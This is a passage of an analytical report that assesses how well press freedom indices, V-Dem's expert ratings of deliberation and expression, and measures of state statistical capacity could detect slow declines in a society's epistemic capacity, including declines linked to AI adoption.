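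Researchers have mostly tested these indices against each other because there is no true value to check them against. Becker, Vlad and Nusser (2007), in *An Evaluation of Press Freedom Indicators*, concluded that the organisations rating press freedom largely agreed. Martin, Abbas and Martins (2016), in *The Validity of Global Press Ratings*, found that RSF's ratings and Freedom House's grew more alike between 2002 and 2014. The ratings also correlated with the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy. This could be because a free press tends to accompany development or because raters rate prosperous countries more leniently, and the correlation can't show which.

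The largest of these comparisons, *Reassessing Measures for Press Freedom* (Ruohonen, 2021), covers 147 countries from 2001 to 2020. It uses eight measures: RSF's index, a single rating of the press from *Freedom in the World*, and six ratings from V-Dem, an academic project in which specialists score many features of democracy. Its main technique, principal component analysis, finds the single combination of the measures that captures the most variation in them. If all eight reflect the same underlying thing, that combination should capture nearly all of the variation.

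In an average year it captured about 95% of the variation between countries, or 96% in the longer comparison without Freedom House. These figures are high, but much of the 96% could come from agreement among V-Dem's own measures, which made up six of the seven in the longer comparison. If those six had agreed perfectly with each other and RSF's index had been unrelated to all of them, the figure would still have been 86%. The actual figure was higher, so RSF's index must agree fairly well with V-Dem's ratings.

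To detect a gradual decline, it matters more whether the indices move together within one country over time. Ruohonen tested this too, and a single component again captured almost 97% of the variation, but this result is much weaker evidence. RSF's scores can range over 100 points and V-Dem's over only a few, and the paper acknowledges that its version of the technique is sensitive to such differences in scale. An index with large numbers can therefore account for most of the variation by itself, even if the others don't follow it.

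Many of the measures also hardly changed over time. In 83 of the 147 countries, the Freedom House rating stayed the same from 2013 to 2020. Ruohonen recommends RSF's index to researchers partly because it varies more, but some of that variation may be noise. Bhutan had no coup or war between 2022 and 2024, yet it fell from 33rd to 147th in RSF's index and lost more than half its points. Either conditions collapsed or different people answered the questionnaire, and RSF doesn't publish the details that would show which.

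As Ruohonen points out, the indices could be valid relative to one another even if they all measured press freedom poorly. Shared sources could easily cause this. The specialists who rate a country for RSF, V-Dem and Freedom House read the same news reports, follow the same trials, and have probably seen each other's rankings, so their agreement may be weak evidence that the scores are accurate. If a country's journalists gradually stopped covering some subject, the raters would all lose the same source, and their scores could all stay high when an accurate measure was most needed.

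### Who are the experts?

India's government has objected to the index more vocally than most, and governments have practical reasons to contest rankings. According to Newslaundry's *Press freedom index* (2023), the Indian government rejects the findings, questions the method and calls the index "non-transparent", while RSF has described this as an attempt to "destabilize" the index. Indian Printer and Publisher reports that the government has previously dismissed international rankings of freedom in India as propaganda-driven and unscientific.

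RSF may be right about the motive, but the complaint about transparency has some merit. RSF chooses the respondents and does not name them. In 2022 it described them as "hundreds" of experts, which means an average of fewer than six for each of the 180 countries. On a panel that small, one new member with stricter standards could noticeably change a country's score, and the published method includes no margin of error.

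RSF has good reason to keep its respondents anonymous, since a journalist in Eritrea who publicly gave the government low marks could face retaliation. CMPF can name its country teams on its website because most of them work in places where this is safe. RSF could still publish how many people answered for each country and how much they disagreed, which would endanger hardly anyone and would settle much of the argument about cases like Bhutan.

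Critics of India's position also point to Afghanistan, which ranked 152nd in 2023 under the Taliban, nine places above India. A count of abuses can mislead, because where reporters have fled or gone silent, there is nobody left to arrest and the abuse score improves. The questionnaire, which makes up fourteen fifteenths of the overall score, is supposed to correct for this. It seems to have done so late for Afghanistan, whose score halved in the 2024 edition, more than two years after the Taliban took power. The Afghan case suggests that the 2023 ranking was wrong, but the more likely error is that Afghanistan's score was too high, which does little to defend India.

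### Western standards and Western money

Revue Conflits' *The RSF ranking and the blind spots of the non-Western world* (2026) argues more broadly that the index is useful for raising the alarm, but that without more local indicators it is a poor guide to understanding a country and risks becoming a moral ranking of the world. The makeup of the panel that helped RSF design the current method gives this some support. Of its five members from outside RSF's staff, two work in Germany and one each in Britain, the United States and South Africa.

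Ruohonen considers much of the criticism about Western bias lightweight and thinks journalists everywhere would probably agree that censorship, harassment and violence violate press freedom. The 2026 rankings don't simply favor the West either, since South Africa, Namibia and Jamaica all finished well ahead of Italy and the United States. Ruohonen's argument works better for killings and arrests than for the sociocultural questions, where respondents must judge which pressures on a journalist are illegitimate. Specialists may disagree, for example, about whether a norm against insulting religion is a taboo or ordinary courtesy.

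Funding raises similar suspicions. DW Akademie noted in 2015 that RSF received money from the French government, and reported RSF's reply that only a fifth of its income came from public institutions. Any favour to France was small, since France ranks 25th and RSF names it among the countries where abusive lawsuits threaten reporters. The European Union co-funds the Media Pluralism Monitor, and a biased result would be more useful to this funder because the European Commission cites the Monitor's results in its annual reports on the rule of law in member states. But governments that dislike a finding can look up the variables behind it and dispute them individually.

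The indices have also been criticised for what they leave out. In 2021, Ruohonen faulted the existing measures for neglecting the finances of the press and the freedom of digital journalism, and noted that a free press is not necessarily trustworthy. RSF's 2022 redesign partly addressed these criticisms by scoring economic pressure separately and updating the questionnaire for digital media. Its definition of press freedom still excludes the quality and reach of journalism. India has about 20,000 daily newspapers, and its publications have a combined circulation of more than 390 million copies, according to RSF's country profile. In Besley and Burgess's study of Indian states, higher newspaper circulation was associated with better disaster relief. A country can have high circulation and still score badly with RSF, because RSF measures how safely and independently journalists can produce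 news, not how many people it reaches.

### A free press that ignores AI

A country whose newsrooms are all safe, solvent and independent could score close to 100 on RSF's index even if none of them investigates how ministries, courts and employers use AI. Nobody would have threatened or sued reporters over the subject, because no reporter had worked on it.

The sociocultural questions might pick up one version of this. They cover pressure on journalists not to challenge certain powers or report on certain subjects, so a taboo on criticising AI companies could lower the score. But editors may also stay silent because they find the subject dull or have nobody on staff who can examine an automated system. Respondents would then have no interference to report, even though the silence would be just as complete.

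Neither RSF's published account of its questions nor CMPF's overview of the Monitor mentions AI, though the overview does mention the rise of digital platforms. Both organisations have good reason to ask how AI affects journalism, for example whether chatbots that summarise the news are taking readers and income from the outlets that produce it. The answers would show whether AI was weakening the press, which bears on circulation, but not whether the press was telling people about AI's role in the rest of society.

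RSF could add a question about how thoroughly the press covers AI, but the answer would barely affect the overall score. As a twenty-third sociocultural question, it would be worth at most 0.87 points out of 100. A country whose press went from covering AI thoroughly to ignoring it completely would lose less than the one point India lost between 2025 and 2026.

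## What do V-Dem's measures of deliberation and access to information capture?

Reporters Without Borders scores the conditions in which journalists work, but a society also needs people to discuss what journalists find. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) tries to measure both. The project, based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, asks several thousand scholars and other specialists to rate the politics of countries they know, and its data cover 1789 to 2025. Three sets of its measures come close to measuring parts of collective epistemic capacity: an index of deliberation, an index of freedom of expression and access to information, and a survey about politics online.

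### Deliberation, mostly among politicians

V-Dem's ideal of deliberation is that respectful, reasoned dialogue should shape public decisions at every level. *Methodology* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with decisions driven by emotional appeals, group loyalty, narrow interests or coercion. Experts judge how close a country comes by answering five questions about what happens when its leaders consider an important policy change. The last column of the table, from the V-Dem Institute's *Structure of V-Dem Indices, Components, and Indicators* (2026), gives the proportion of each indicator's variation that the others do not share.

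| Indicator | What the experts judge | Variation not shared |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoned justification | Whether political elites give public reasons for their positions | 34% |
| Common good | Whether they justify those positions by the good of society | 60% |
| Respect for counterarguments | Whether they acknowledge and respect opposing arguments | 33% |
| Range of consultation | How widely leaders consult at elite levels | 25% |
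| Engaged society | How widely and independently the public debates the policy | 24% |

Four of the five questions are about elites, and only "engaged society" is about everyone else. It is also the indicator most closely correlated with the other four. Appeals to the common good vary largely independently of the other indicators, presumably because almost any politician can make them, so they have the least influence on the index.

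None of the questions is about whether the arguments are true. In 1959 a Chinese official could have publicly justified the state's grain collection at length, entirely in terms of the common good, using harvest figures that were badly wrong. A society whose leaders argue politely and consult widely has good channels for passing on and contesting findings, but it may have nobody producing them. In this report's terms, the index mainly measures circulation, and the question about public debate provides some evidence on uptake.

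The questions also don't cover who did the reasoning. A ministry that used AI to draft a careful justification for every decision might score higher than one whose officials explained their decisions badly, even if the AI had also made the first ministry's decisions.

### Two indices with similar names

V-Dem publishes the deliberative *component* index, which combines the five indicators, and a deliberative *democracy* index, which adds elections and political freedoms. The second is a composite of *D*, the deliberative component, and *P*, V-Dem's score for electoral democracy. Both run from 0 to 1:

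deliberative democracy = 0.25*P*^1.585 + 0.25*D* + 0.5*P*^1.585*D*

The first two terms add to a country's score for elections or deliberation alone, and the last adds to it only when the country has both. V-Dem chose the exponent so that a country with perfect deliberation and an electoral score of 0.5 would score exactly 0.5 overall. Raising 0.5 to that power gives one third, so the three terms add up to 0.083 + 0.25 + 0.167 = 0.5.

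A country with fairly good elections (*P* = 0.8) and middling deliberation (*D* = 0.6) has an electoral term of 0.8^1.585, or about 0.70, and an overall score of 0.176 + 0.15 + 0.211, or 0.54. If deliberation halves to 0.3, the overall score falls to 0.36. It also falls to 0.36 if deliberation stays at 0.6 and the electoral score drops from 0.8 to 0.54. The component index is therefore better suited to studying how well a society reasons, because the democracy index cannot distinguish worse deliberation from worse elections.

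### Freedom to publish and freedom to speak

The index of freedom of expression and alternative sources of information has eight indicators:

- government censorship of the media;
- harassment of journalists;
- self-censorship by the media;
- bias against the opposition in the media;
- whether print and broadcast outlets criticise the government;
- whether they carry a range of political perspectives;
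- whether ordinary people can discuss politics freely;
- freedom of academic and cultural expression.

V-Dem's measure of access to information is the best long-running measure of whether anyone suppresses findings before they reach the public. It covers more than a press index does because it includes lectures and conversations, which also spread news. For example, a doctor who finds lead in children's blood might tell colleagues and parents before she tells a newspaper.

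The eight indicators are closely correlated. At most 36% of the variation in any one of them is unique to it, so they probably reflect a common trait. But six of them come from V-Dem's survey on the media, and mostly the same people will have answered all six for a given country. Agreement among these six is therefore weaker evidence of a common trait than agreement among six separate panels would be.

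Of the eight measures, self-censorship is the most interesting when a change is slow or unwelcome. It is surely also one of the hardest to rate, because an expert has to judge how many stories editors decided not to run. She will know mainly about the subjects her friends in journalism complain of avoiding.

### Thirty-seven questions about the internet, none about AI

People get a shrinking share of their news from print and broadcasting, and V-Dem's main index measures little about their other sources. The Digital Society Project, a group of political scientists who use V-Dem's experts and methods, fills some of this gap with a survey covering 2000 to 2025. Facebook paid for part of the initial data collection. *Digital Society Survey Codebook* (Mechkova, Pemstein and colleagues, 2026) sets out all 37 questions. One is "How often does the government shut down domestic access to the Internet?"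 Others concern false information from governments and parties, surveillance of social media, online hate speech and the arrest of people for political posts. Most questions have a scale of four or five points, each with a description.

No question, instruction or glossary entry in the March 2026 edition mentions AI. The examples of social media include Friendster, Google+ and Myspace, but not TikTok. Experts can still record some effects of AI. If a government used it to produce more propaganda or to read every citizen's posts, the ratings for false information and surveillance should get worse. But they would get worse by the same amount if thousands of clerks did the same work, so the ratings can't show whether AI was the cause.

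V-Dem's definitions don't clearly cover chatbots. The codebook defines the internet broadly enough to include them, but it defines social media as platforms on which people share content with other people, which excludes private conversations with a chatbot. "Domestic online media" covers any source in the country that reports on current events, so one American expert might count a chatbot that summarises the news while another leaves it out. The two experts would then be rating different things, and readers couldn't tell this from the scores.

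The survey would be hard to interpret as a measure of epistemic capacity, as its question about online media shows. Experts rate how similarly the major online outlets present political news. Large differences suggest that citizens lack a shared account of events, which is bad for uptake. But outlets also agree when a government dictates what they publish, and they might come to agree because their writers all rely on the same AI model, one of the feedback loops that worry Yang and colleagues. This agreement would appear in the survey as less division.

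The other question is whether the main online outlets represent a wide range of political perspectives, which is about as close as the survey comes to measuring pluralism. V-Dem calculates scores by running simulations from different starting points, and the runs should settle on nearly the same answer. In the 2026 data, the runs for this question did not converge for any group of quantities in the model, including the country scores. Mechkova and colleagues advise caution with this question, and a researcher looking for small changes should probably leave it out.

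### How V-Dem turns five opinions into one score

V-Dem aims for at least five experts on each question for each country, and in the 2026 edition it recruited an average of 5.1 for each survey. These panels are no larger than those behind many press freedom scores, but V-Dem processes the answers much more carefully.

Its statistical model starts from the idea that a country has a true position on some continuous scale, say of freedom from official disinformation. An expert perceives this position imperfectly:

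perceived value = true value + error

The expert then turns her perception into one of the questionnaire's answers, using her own thresholds, the points on the underlying scale where one answer gives way to the next. Experts also differ in reliability, and the model gives more weight to answers from reliable experts, who make smaller errors.

Suppose Ana and Ben rate how often their government spreads false information on social media. The true value is 0.5, on a scale where 0 is roughly the average for all countries and years, and both perceive it exactly. Ana switches from answering 2 ("about half the time") to 3 ("rarely") at 0.2, while Ben, who is stricter, switches at 0.8. So Ana answers 3 and Ben answers 2, even though they perceive the same value.

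A plain average would give 2.5. If Ana then left and someone as strict as Ben replaced her, the average would drop to 2 without any change in the government's behaviour. A model that accounts for their thresholds can instead use their disagreement to narrow the range, because Ana's answer puts the true value above 0.2 and Ben's puts it below 0.8.

V-Dem needs different experts to rate the same cases in order to estimate the thresholds. About 600 experts, some 12% of the total, have coded more than one country over many years. V-Dem also offers experts short descriptions of imaginary countries to rate. Ben and Ana read the same description, so if Ben gives the country a lower rating, the difference must come from their standards or their attention.

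Like RSF, V-Dem keeps its experts' names secret, but it publishes their individual ratings, the number of experts behind each score and a margin of uncertainty. It advises against using any score based on three or fewer experts. An unexplained fall like Bhutan's in the RSF index would be much easier to investigate in V-Dem's data. V-Dem also checked whether experts' age, sex, education, employment or views on democracy predicted their ratings. According to Coppedge and colleagues, only country of origin consistently did, and experts rated their own country more harshly than outsiders did. This is some evidence against the complaint that such scores mostly reflect foreign disapproval.

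Relying on agreement can make the score slow to reflect a change that one expert notices before the others. Her lower mark is outnumbered four to one, and if she is often ahead of her colleagues, the model may even rate her as unreliable. If all five experts miss something, the model will still produce a score with little uncertainty.

### Rating a decade at a time

V-Dem's data have a value for every year, but they may track slow change less well than that suggests, because experts tend to rate whole periods as units. Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this tendency in *The V-Dem Measurement Model*, which describes the statistics. The online questionnaire makes it easy to rate this way, since an expert can click on a rating and drag it across as many years as she likes.

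For most political history, it is reasonable for an expert to give consecutive years the same rating. A historian may know that censorship was harsh under one president and mild under the next, but have no basis for separating 1954 from 1955. But thirty identical ratings entered with one movement of the mouse are not thirty separate pieces of evidence, so V-Dem treats a run of years in which no expert changed a rating as one year. This also gives more influence to experts who rated several countries, which makes countries easier to compare.

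The problem arises when change is gradual. Suppose the true value in Ana and Ben's country starts at 0.5 and falls by 0.05 a year. Ana's answer stays at 3 until the value drops below 0.2, in the seventh year. If Ben's next threshold down is at −0.4, he doesn't change his answer until the nineteenth. For six years neither changes their answer, and V-Dem's model treats the whole period as one unchanging year. When Ana then switches to 2, the steady decline appears in the data as a sudden drop.

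A larger panel would help, because experts with different thresholds would change their ratings in different years. Errors would also help a little if experts made a fresh judgement each year, because an expert near her threshold would sometimes fall on one side and sometimes on the other, but this benefit is lost when experts repeat last year's answer.

V-Dem's rule for identifying countries in decline has a similar blind spot. An episode of "autocratization", V-Dem's term for a country becoming less democratic, begins when the electoral democracy index falls by more than 0.01 in a year, and counts once the falls add up to more than 0.1. A country that lost 0.009 every year would lose 0.18 in two decades without ever starting an episode. The strictness is still reasonable, because it helps researchers avoid mistaking noise for decline.

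V-Dem recalculates its entire dataset each year and dates an episode from when the decline began, so a decline that experts recognise late can still be dated correctly. This is useful to historians, but the scores published during the decline would have looked stable to people living through it.

### What the 2026 data show

*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) compares scores ten years apart. It counts a country as better or worse on an index if its score moved by at least 0.05 and the two scores' margins of uncertainty do not overlap.

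| Index | Worse, 1990–2000 | Better, 1990–2000 | Worse, 2015–2025 | Better, 2015–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom of expression | 5 | 52 | 44 | 11 |
| Deliberation | 9 | 41 | 26 | 11 |

Among the individual indicators, government censorship of the media became substantially worse in 44 countries between 2015 and 2025, media self-censorship in 39, elite consultation in 37 and public engagement in policy debates in 34. The executive summary describes the 44 countries with less freedom of expression as "declining in 2025", although the change is measured over ten years. Of the 179 countries V-Dem compared, about 124 showed no clear change in freedom of expression.

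The largest change in 2025 was in the United States. Its score for liberal democracy, which combines elections with civil liberties and limits on the executive, fell from 0.75 to 0.57. This 24% drop was the country's largest in a single year since its series began in 1789, and it moved the country from 20th place to 51st. The US score for freedom of expression fell from 0.94 in 2023 to 0.73 in 2025, its lowest since the end of the Second World War. The score for Congress's ability to constrain the president fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in one year.

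The liberal democracy index uses the same formula as the deliberative one, with a liberal component in place of *D*, so anyone can check the American figure. The electoral score for 2025 is 0.74. The liberal component is the average of three scores: 0.61 for Congress, 0.84 for the courts and 0.82 for civil rights and equality before the law. The formula gives 0.58, and the difference from the published 0.57 comes from rounding and the simulations. V-Dem updates most of its election ratings only in election years, so the 2025 figure still includes experts' ratings of the 2024 election.

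Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators think Nord and colleagues' report overstates some of its conclusions. In a commentary at the back of the report, they stand by the data but object to the emphasis on population-weighted averages, which India and the United States can move almost by themselves. Democracy is back to its 1978 level by the weighted average, but only to its 1995 level if every country counts equally. From 2024 to 2025, the unweighted average for liberal democracy fell only from 0.374 to 0.372, and 175 of the 179 countries had no statistically significant change.

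These results show that experts can register a fast, public attack on institutions within a year, and that they don't lower every country's score when one country makes headlines. Neither result is a strong test of whether experts would register a slow change that received little coverage.

### Have the experts simply become gloomier?

Little and Meng (2024), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, questioned whether democracy had declined globally over the previous decade. They replaced expert ratings with facts that researchers can count or look up, such as how often governing parties lose elections, whether leaders respect term limits and how many attacks journalists suffer. They found little evidence of a decline on these indicators.

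Little and Meng considered two explanations for the gap. Leaders might have switched to subtler methods that leave elections and term limits formally intact, or experts might have become stricter. After years of books and articles about democratic decline, a specialist might judge the same conduct more severely than in 2005. V-Dem's model corrects for differences between experts, but it gives each expert one set of thresholds for all years, so a general hardening of standards would appear as a decline in democracy. Little and Meng argued that the existing evidence did not establish a real decline that only subjective judgement could detect, but they did not rule one out.

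Members of the V-Dem team replied the same year in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, 2024). They argued that countable indicators cover only part of democracy and that choosing and compiling them also requires judgement. They also found little evidence that V-Dem's experts had grown harsher over time. Their point about coverage is strong, because a president who wins narrowly after taking over the television stations looks the same in a table of election results as one who wins narrowly in a fair contest.

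In another test, *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* (Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues, 2024) examined 19 waves of surveys by Bright Line Watch, which regularly asks American political scientists and members of the public to rate democracy in the United States. Political scientists who had answered more of the surveys, had coded for V-Dem or were vocal about American democracy on Twitter were no more pessimistic than their colleagues. If a gloomy professional culture were pulling the ratings down, these political scientists should have been the most pessimistic, because they were the most immersed in it.

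This makes bias that spreads through repeated participation or online argument less likely. The comparison is among political scientists, so it would not reveal a pessimism that the whole profession shared, and it covers only one country. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues say it is not a direct test of Little and Meng's hypothesis.

The four principal investigators' commentary suggests that Little and Meng may disagree with V-Dem less than it first appears. Among countries that still hold regular elections, V-Dem's own average for election quality has stayed flat over the last decade. The global decline began with freedom of expression and association, and coups added to it more recently. Little and Meng's indicators rely heavily on elections, so they should show little change even if V-Dem's experts are right about the rest. The remaining dispute is over things that are hard to count, which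 include most of what matters for epistemic capacity.

V-Dem could use its descriptions of imaginary countries to check whether its experts' standards change over time. The descriptions stay the same, so if experts rated them every few years, a steady fall in the ratings would be good evidence of stricter standards, and a steady rise would show that the experts were getting used to worse conditions. The second error is more dangerous when real conditions worsen slowly, because it can hide the decline.

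The same dispute would probably arise over gradual disempowerment. Governing parties might lose elections as often as before and leaders might respect every term limit, so indicators like Little and Meng's would stay normal. Expert ratings could in principle fall, for instance if specialists judged that ministers no longer consulted anyone before adopting an AI system's recommendations. But the specialists would have to know how ministries made decisions, and sceptics could reasonably ask whether the ministries had changed or only the raters' mood.

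## How well can a state observe its own society, and its use of AI?

V-Dem's experts can only rate what they can find out, and much of what anyone knows about a country starts as a government record. Reporters, economists and opposition parties take unemployment rates and harvest figures from official statisticians. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott described how governments made society "legible" by collecting such records. Rulers in early modern Europe often had only a rough idea how many people they governed, who owned which field or how much grain a village could spare. Over several centuries, their officials imposed permanent surnames, uniform weights, land registers and censuses so that a clerk in the capital could look up what only the neighbours had known.

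They did this largely to collect taxes and find soldiers, and Scott stressed that legibility helps a predatory government as much as a kind one. Legibility is a form of sensing, in this report's terms, and a state may keep what it learns to itself. What a state records also depends on what it needs. *No taxation without informational foundation* (vom Hau, Peres-Cajías and Soifer, 2023) traces the link between legibility and taxation across many countries and through the histories of Argentina and Chile. If a state's revenue came to depend less on people's work, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, the state would have one less reason to count people carefully.

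### Judging a state by people's ages

Researchers can gauge how well a state knows its society by looking for mistakes in its census. People who don't know their exact age tend to give a round number, so a careless census records too many people aged 30, 40 and 50. Demographers call this age heaping. Lee and Zhang (2013), in *The Art of Counting the Governed*, linked the accuracy of a census to the state's presence among its people, and their later work covers 370 censuses taken between 1960 and 2012. Their main measure is the Myers index, which compares how many people report an age ending in each digit.

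Suppose a census of a thousand adults in an invented district gives these results:

| Last digit of age | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 190 | 60 | 90 | 70 | 70 | 170 | 80 | 80 | 110 | 80 |
| Difference from 100 | +90 | −40 | −10 | −30 | −30 | +70 | −20 | −20 | +10 | −20 |

With accurate ages, each digit should have about 100 people. Ignoring the signs, the differences from 100 add up to 340. Half of that is 170, or 17% of the district, so the Myers index is 17. At least 17% of these adults must have given an age with the wrong last digit. If everyone had given an age ending in 0, the index would be 90, its maximum. The full method also accounts for deaths, which leave a population with more 30-year-olds than 39-year-olds even when everyone reports their age accurately. It starts the count at each of the ten digits in turn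 and combines the results, which removes the advantage of the low digits.

Lee and Zhang found that states with more accurate age data did better at collecting taxes and providing public services. But it isn't obvious that the index measures the state. A'Hearn, Delfino and Nuvolari, who re-examined the Italian census of 1871, point out that economic historians attribute the same pattern to how well people could count, political scientists to the state, and others to culture. A farmer may give his age as 40 because no official ever registered his birth, because he can't subtract, or because nobody in his village cares about exact ages.

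The index also stops being useful once a country registers nearly every birth. Heaping then almost disappears, and the score stays near zero even if the statistical office is losing its staff.

Brambor, Goenaga and colleagues (2020), in *The Lay of the Land*, measure institutions instead. They recorded whether each of 85 states, from 1789 onwards, had five things: a regular and reliable census, statistical yearbooks, a civil register of births and deaths, a population register and a government statistical agency. They treat "information capacity" as a latent trait and estimate it with item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for scoring exams. In a simple version, the probability that a state has a given institution is

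1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − b))

where θ is the state's capacity and *b* is how demanding the institution is. A state with θ = 1 has an 88% chance of having an easy institution (*b* = −1) and only a 27% chance of having a hard one (*b* = 2). Researchers then work backwards from the institutions a state has to the value of θ that fits them best. In this simple version, two states with the same number of institutions get the same θ, whichever ones they have. Fuller versions give more weight to the institutions that best separate high-capacity states from low-capacity ones.

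Brambor and colleagues found that extending the vote to more people was associated with higher information capacity, while greater political competition was not. Their index is useful for comparing 1850 with 1950, but much less informative about a rich country today. Such a country has usually had the institutions the index counts for generations, and would keep its score as long as they existed on paper.

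### What the World Bank scores

The World Bank is the main source for current comparisons of statistical capacity. Its older Statistical Capacity Indicator concentrated on what statistical offices produced and how. According to the World Bank's *Statistical Performance Indicators (SPI)*, the older indicator left out labour force surveys, business surveys and administrative records, and didn't cover how offices released their data, how governments funded the offices or whether anyone found the results useful. A country could therefore score well even if nobody read its statistics.

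The World Bank has since replaced it with the Statistical Performance Indicators. Stacy and Dang (2021) attribute the change to how fast the production and use of data were evolving. The new system has 51 indicators, grouped into 22 dimensions and five pillars. For each pillar, the right-hand column below gives a failure that would leave the score largely unchanged.

| Pillar | What earns a high score | What it could miss |
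|---|---|---|
| Data use | Demand for the country's figures, measured mainly through their use by international bodies | Ministers and voters ignore the figures |
| Data services | Open data and good-quality releases | The office releases false figures promptly |
| Data products | Reporting on important indicators, such as poverty | A new problem is not on the list |
| Data sources | Censuses, surveys and administrative records exist | Hardly anyone answers the survey |
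| Data infrastructure | Laws, standards, skills and money | A president fires the chief statistician and leaves the law alone |

The overall score runs from 0 to 100. Many countries score above 90, and only South Sudan scored below 30 in 2024, according to *How good is your country at statistics?*. The five pillars cover more of the chain from sensing to uptake than age heaping does, but countries earn most of the points for having things such as a survey, a law or a website.

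Open Data Watch's Open Data Inventory is narrower. ICESCO's *Open Data Inventory Index* explains the inventory's two scores: coverage, the range of subjects on which a country publishes data, from health to the environment, and openness, how easily people can get and reuse the data. The World Bank uses the openness score as one of its indicators, so the two measures agree partly because they share that score.

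*Measuring the statistical performance of countries* reports that the World Bank's index correlates strongly with measures of education, governance and poverty. These correlations are hard to interpret, because good statistics may help a country develop, or rich countries may be able to afford statisticians. RSF's index has a similar correlation with development, which is just as hard to interpret.

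### Complete figures can still be false

In 1959, China's officials reported harvests promptly and in full, but their figures were wrong, and nothing in these scores would have stopped them. To find out whether statistics are true, researchers need a second source that the government doesn't control. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, used satellite pictures of the Earth at night for this. Growing economies tend to get brighter, and a government can't easily fake this.

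Martinez compared how much economic growth democracies and autocracies reported for the same increase in light. If, for example, an increase that goes with 3% growth in democracies goes with reported growth of 4.05% in autocracies, either light means something different in autocracies or they are inflating their figures. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by roughly 35%, as in this example. An economy that really grew by 4% a year would be 48% larger after a decade, but official figures showing 5.4% a year would make it 69% larger.

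An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2017), tested whether the gap arises because dictatorships have different economies, for example with fewer street lamps per factory. It found that economic structure, urbanisation, electrification and statistical capacity did not explain the gap. The exaggeration also grows in years of low growth, before elections and after a country loses its eligibility for certain foreign aid, which is even harder to explain innocently. Martinez said in an interview with the Harris School of Public Policy that autocracies inflate their figures for public investment and government consumption, which nobody outside can verify, but not their trade figures, which their trading partners can check.

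The method estimates an average, so it can't show that a particular government invented a particular figure. But the finding about statistical capacity counts against using the World Bank's scores as a measure of honesty. A skilled statistical office can also falsify data, and sometimes the skilled officials are the ones in danger. According to the Becker Friedman Institute, the Soviet state executed the organisers of its 1937 census because the results were unsatisfactory.

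*Population Census, State Legibility, and Politics of Data in China* (2024) suggests measuring how well the state can collect information separately from how much officials distort it as they pass it up the hierarchy. The distinction is useful well beyond China, because a country can get better at collecting information while its officials distort it more, and an index of collection capacity would show only the improvement.

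### Damage that the scores were slow to show

Since about 2010, official statistics have deteriorated in several countries that still have excellent statistical laws and websites, because fewer people answer surveys. In the United States, about nine in ten sampled households used to respond to the monthly survey behind the unemployment rate, but fewer than seven in ten did in 2025. The response rate for Britain's Labour Force Survey fell from nearly half in the early 2010s to under a fifth in 2023. That October, the Office for National Statistics suspended the survey's estimates because it no longer trusted them, and for several months the Bank of England had to set interest rates without a reliable unemployment figure.

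A low response rate doesn't automatically make a result wrong. It does so if the people who stopped answering differ from those who still answer, which is hard to check precisely because they don't answer. (Fake respondents are a separate problem.)

On 1 August 2025 President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, hours after the bureau had cut its estimates of job growth in May and June by a combined 258,000. He called the figures rigged and gave no evidence. Revisions are routine because many employers report late, and falling response rates tend to make revisions larger. Future commissioners now know that they could lose their job over an unwelcome correction, though this doesn't mean that later figures are false. That autumn a government shutdown stopped the household interviews, so the United States has no unemployment rate for October 2025,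 the first month missing since the series began in 1948.

Poorer countries lost more when the US government halted the Demographic and Health Surveys in February 2025, as part of the same foreign aid cuts that took the famine warning service offline. The US-funded programme had collected data on births, child deaths, nutrition and disease in about 90 countries since 1984. In countries that register few deaths, these surveys are often the main evidence of how many children die. The Gates Foundation later paid for some of the unfinished work.

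The World Bank's scores could not have provided a warning in time. The World Bank's *New Statistical Performance Indicators (SPI) data release* (2025) dates from 24 November 2025, almost four months after McEntarfer's dismissal, but its newest results are for 2024. Newer data would not have fixed everything. A health survey earns a country points for up to ten years, so a cancelled survey lowers the score long after the cancellation. The dismissal changed no law and closed no survey, and a country can keep full marks for running a survey while its response rate halves. These indices work tolerably well for their original purpose of showing donors and governments where a statistical system needs building, but they are poor at giving early warning that one is deteriorating.

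### Counting the firms that use AI

A well-run statistical office could still fail to count the right thing. For example, a country would not score lower on the World Bank's list for having no figures on AI. Some offices have started to collect these figures, mostly from businesses.

The US Census Bureau surveys firms every two weeks, and in September 2023 it began asking whether they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. The share answering yes rose from 3.7% to nearly 10% in two years. In late 2025 the bureau changed the question to cover AI in any business function, and the share jumped to about 17%. A bakery that used a chatbot only to write its job advertisements could correctly have answered no to the first version and yes to the second. The jump was mostly due to the change of wording, so plotting the two series as one line would wrongly suggest a sudden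 boom in AI use.

Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, instead gives firms a list of technologies, such as speech recognition and text analysis, and counts a firm as using AI if it uses at least one. By this measure, 8% of firms used AI in 2023, 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. The 2025 figure is twice the American one from that autumn, when American firms were still answering the older question, but the two are not directly comparable. Eurostat leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, which are less likely to use AI and make up most American firms. Using a list can also raise the count, because a manager who would never describe the company's phone menu as AI may recognise it under "speech recognition".

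Each series is useful on its own as long as its wording stays the same, and both show a steep rise. But neither is a good measure of human influence. The bakery counts as one user of AI, and so does a warehouse company whose software hires, schedules and dismisses its staff. As adoption approaches 100%, the figure will level off. A state that watched only this figure would then conclude that the change was over, even if firms kept handing more decisions to AI.

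### Registers that depend on volunteers

Governments also use AI, and several have built public registers of where they use it. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened theirs in 2020, and the Dutch government followed with a national one in 2022. American federal agencies publish yearly inventories, which listed more than 1,700 uses of AI in 2024, over twice as many as the year before.

The American total could have doubled because agencies used more AI or because they became better at reporting it, and we can't tell which from the inventories alone. Reporting can fall far short of use, as it did in Britain. The government made its register compulsory for central departments in early 2024, and by January 2025 the register held 33 records. A parliamentary committee that examined the matter did not treat 33 as the total number of algorithms that ministries used.

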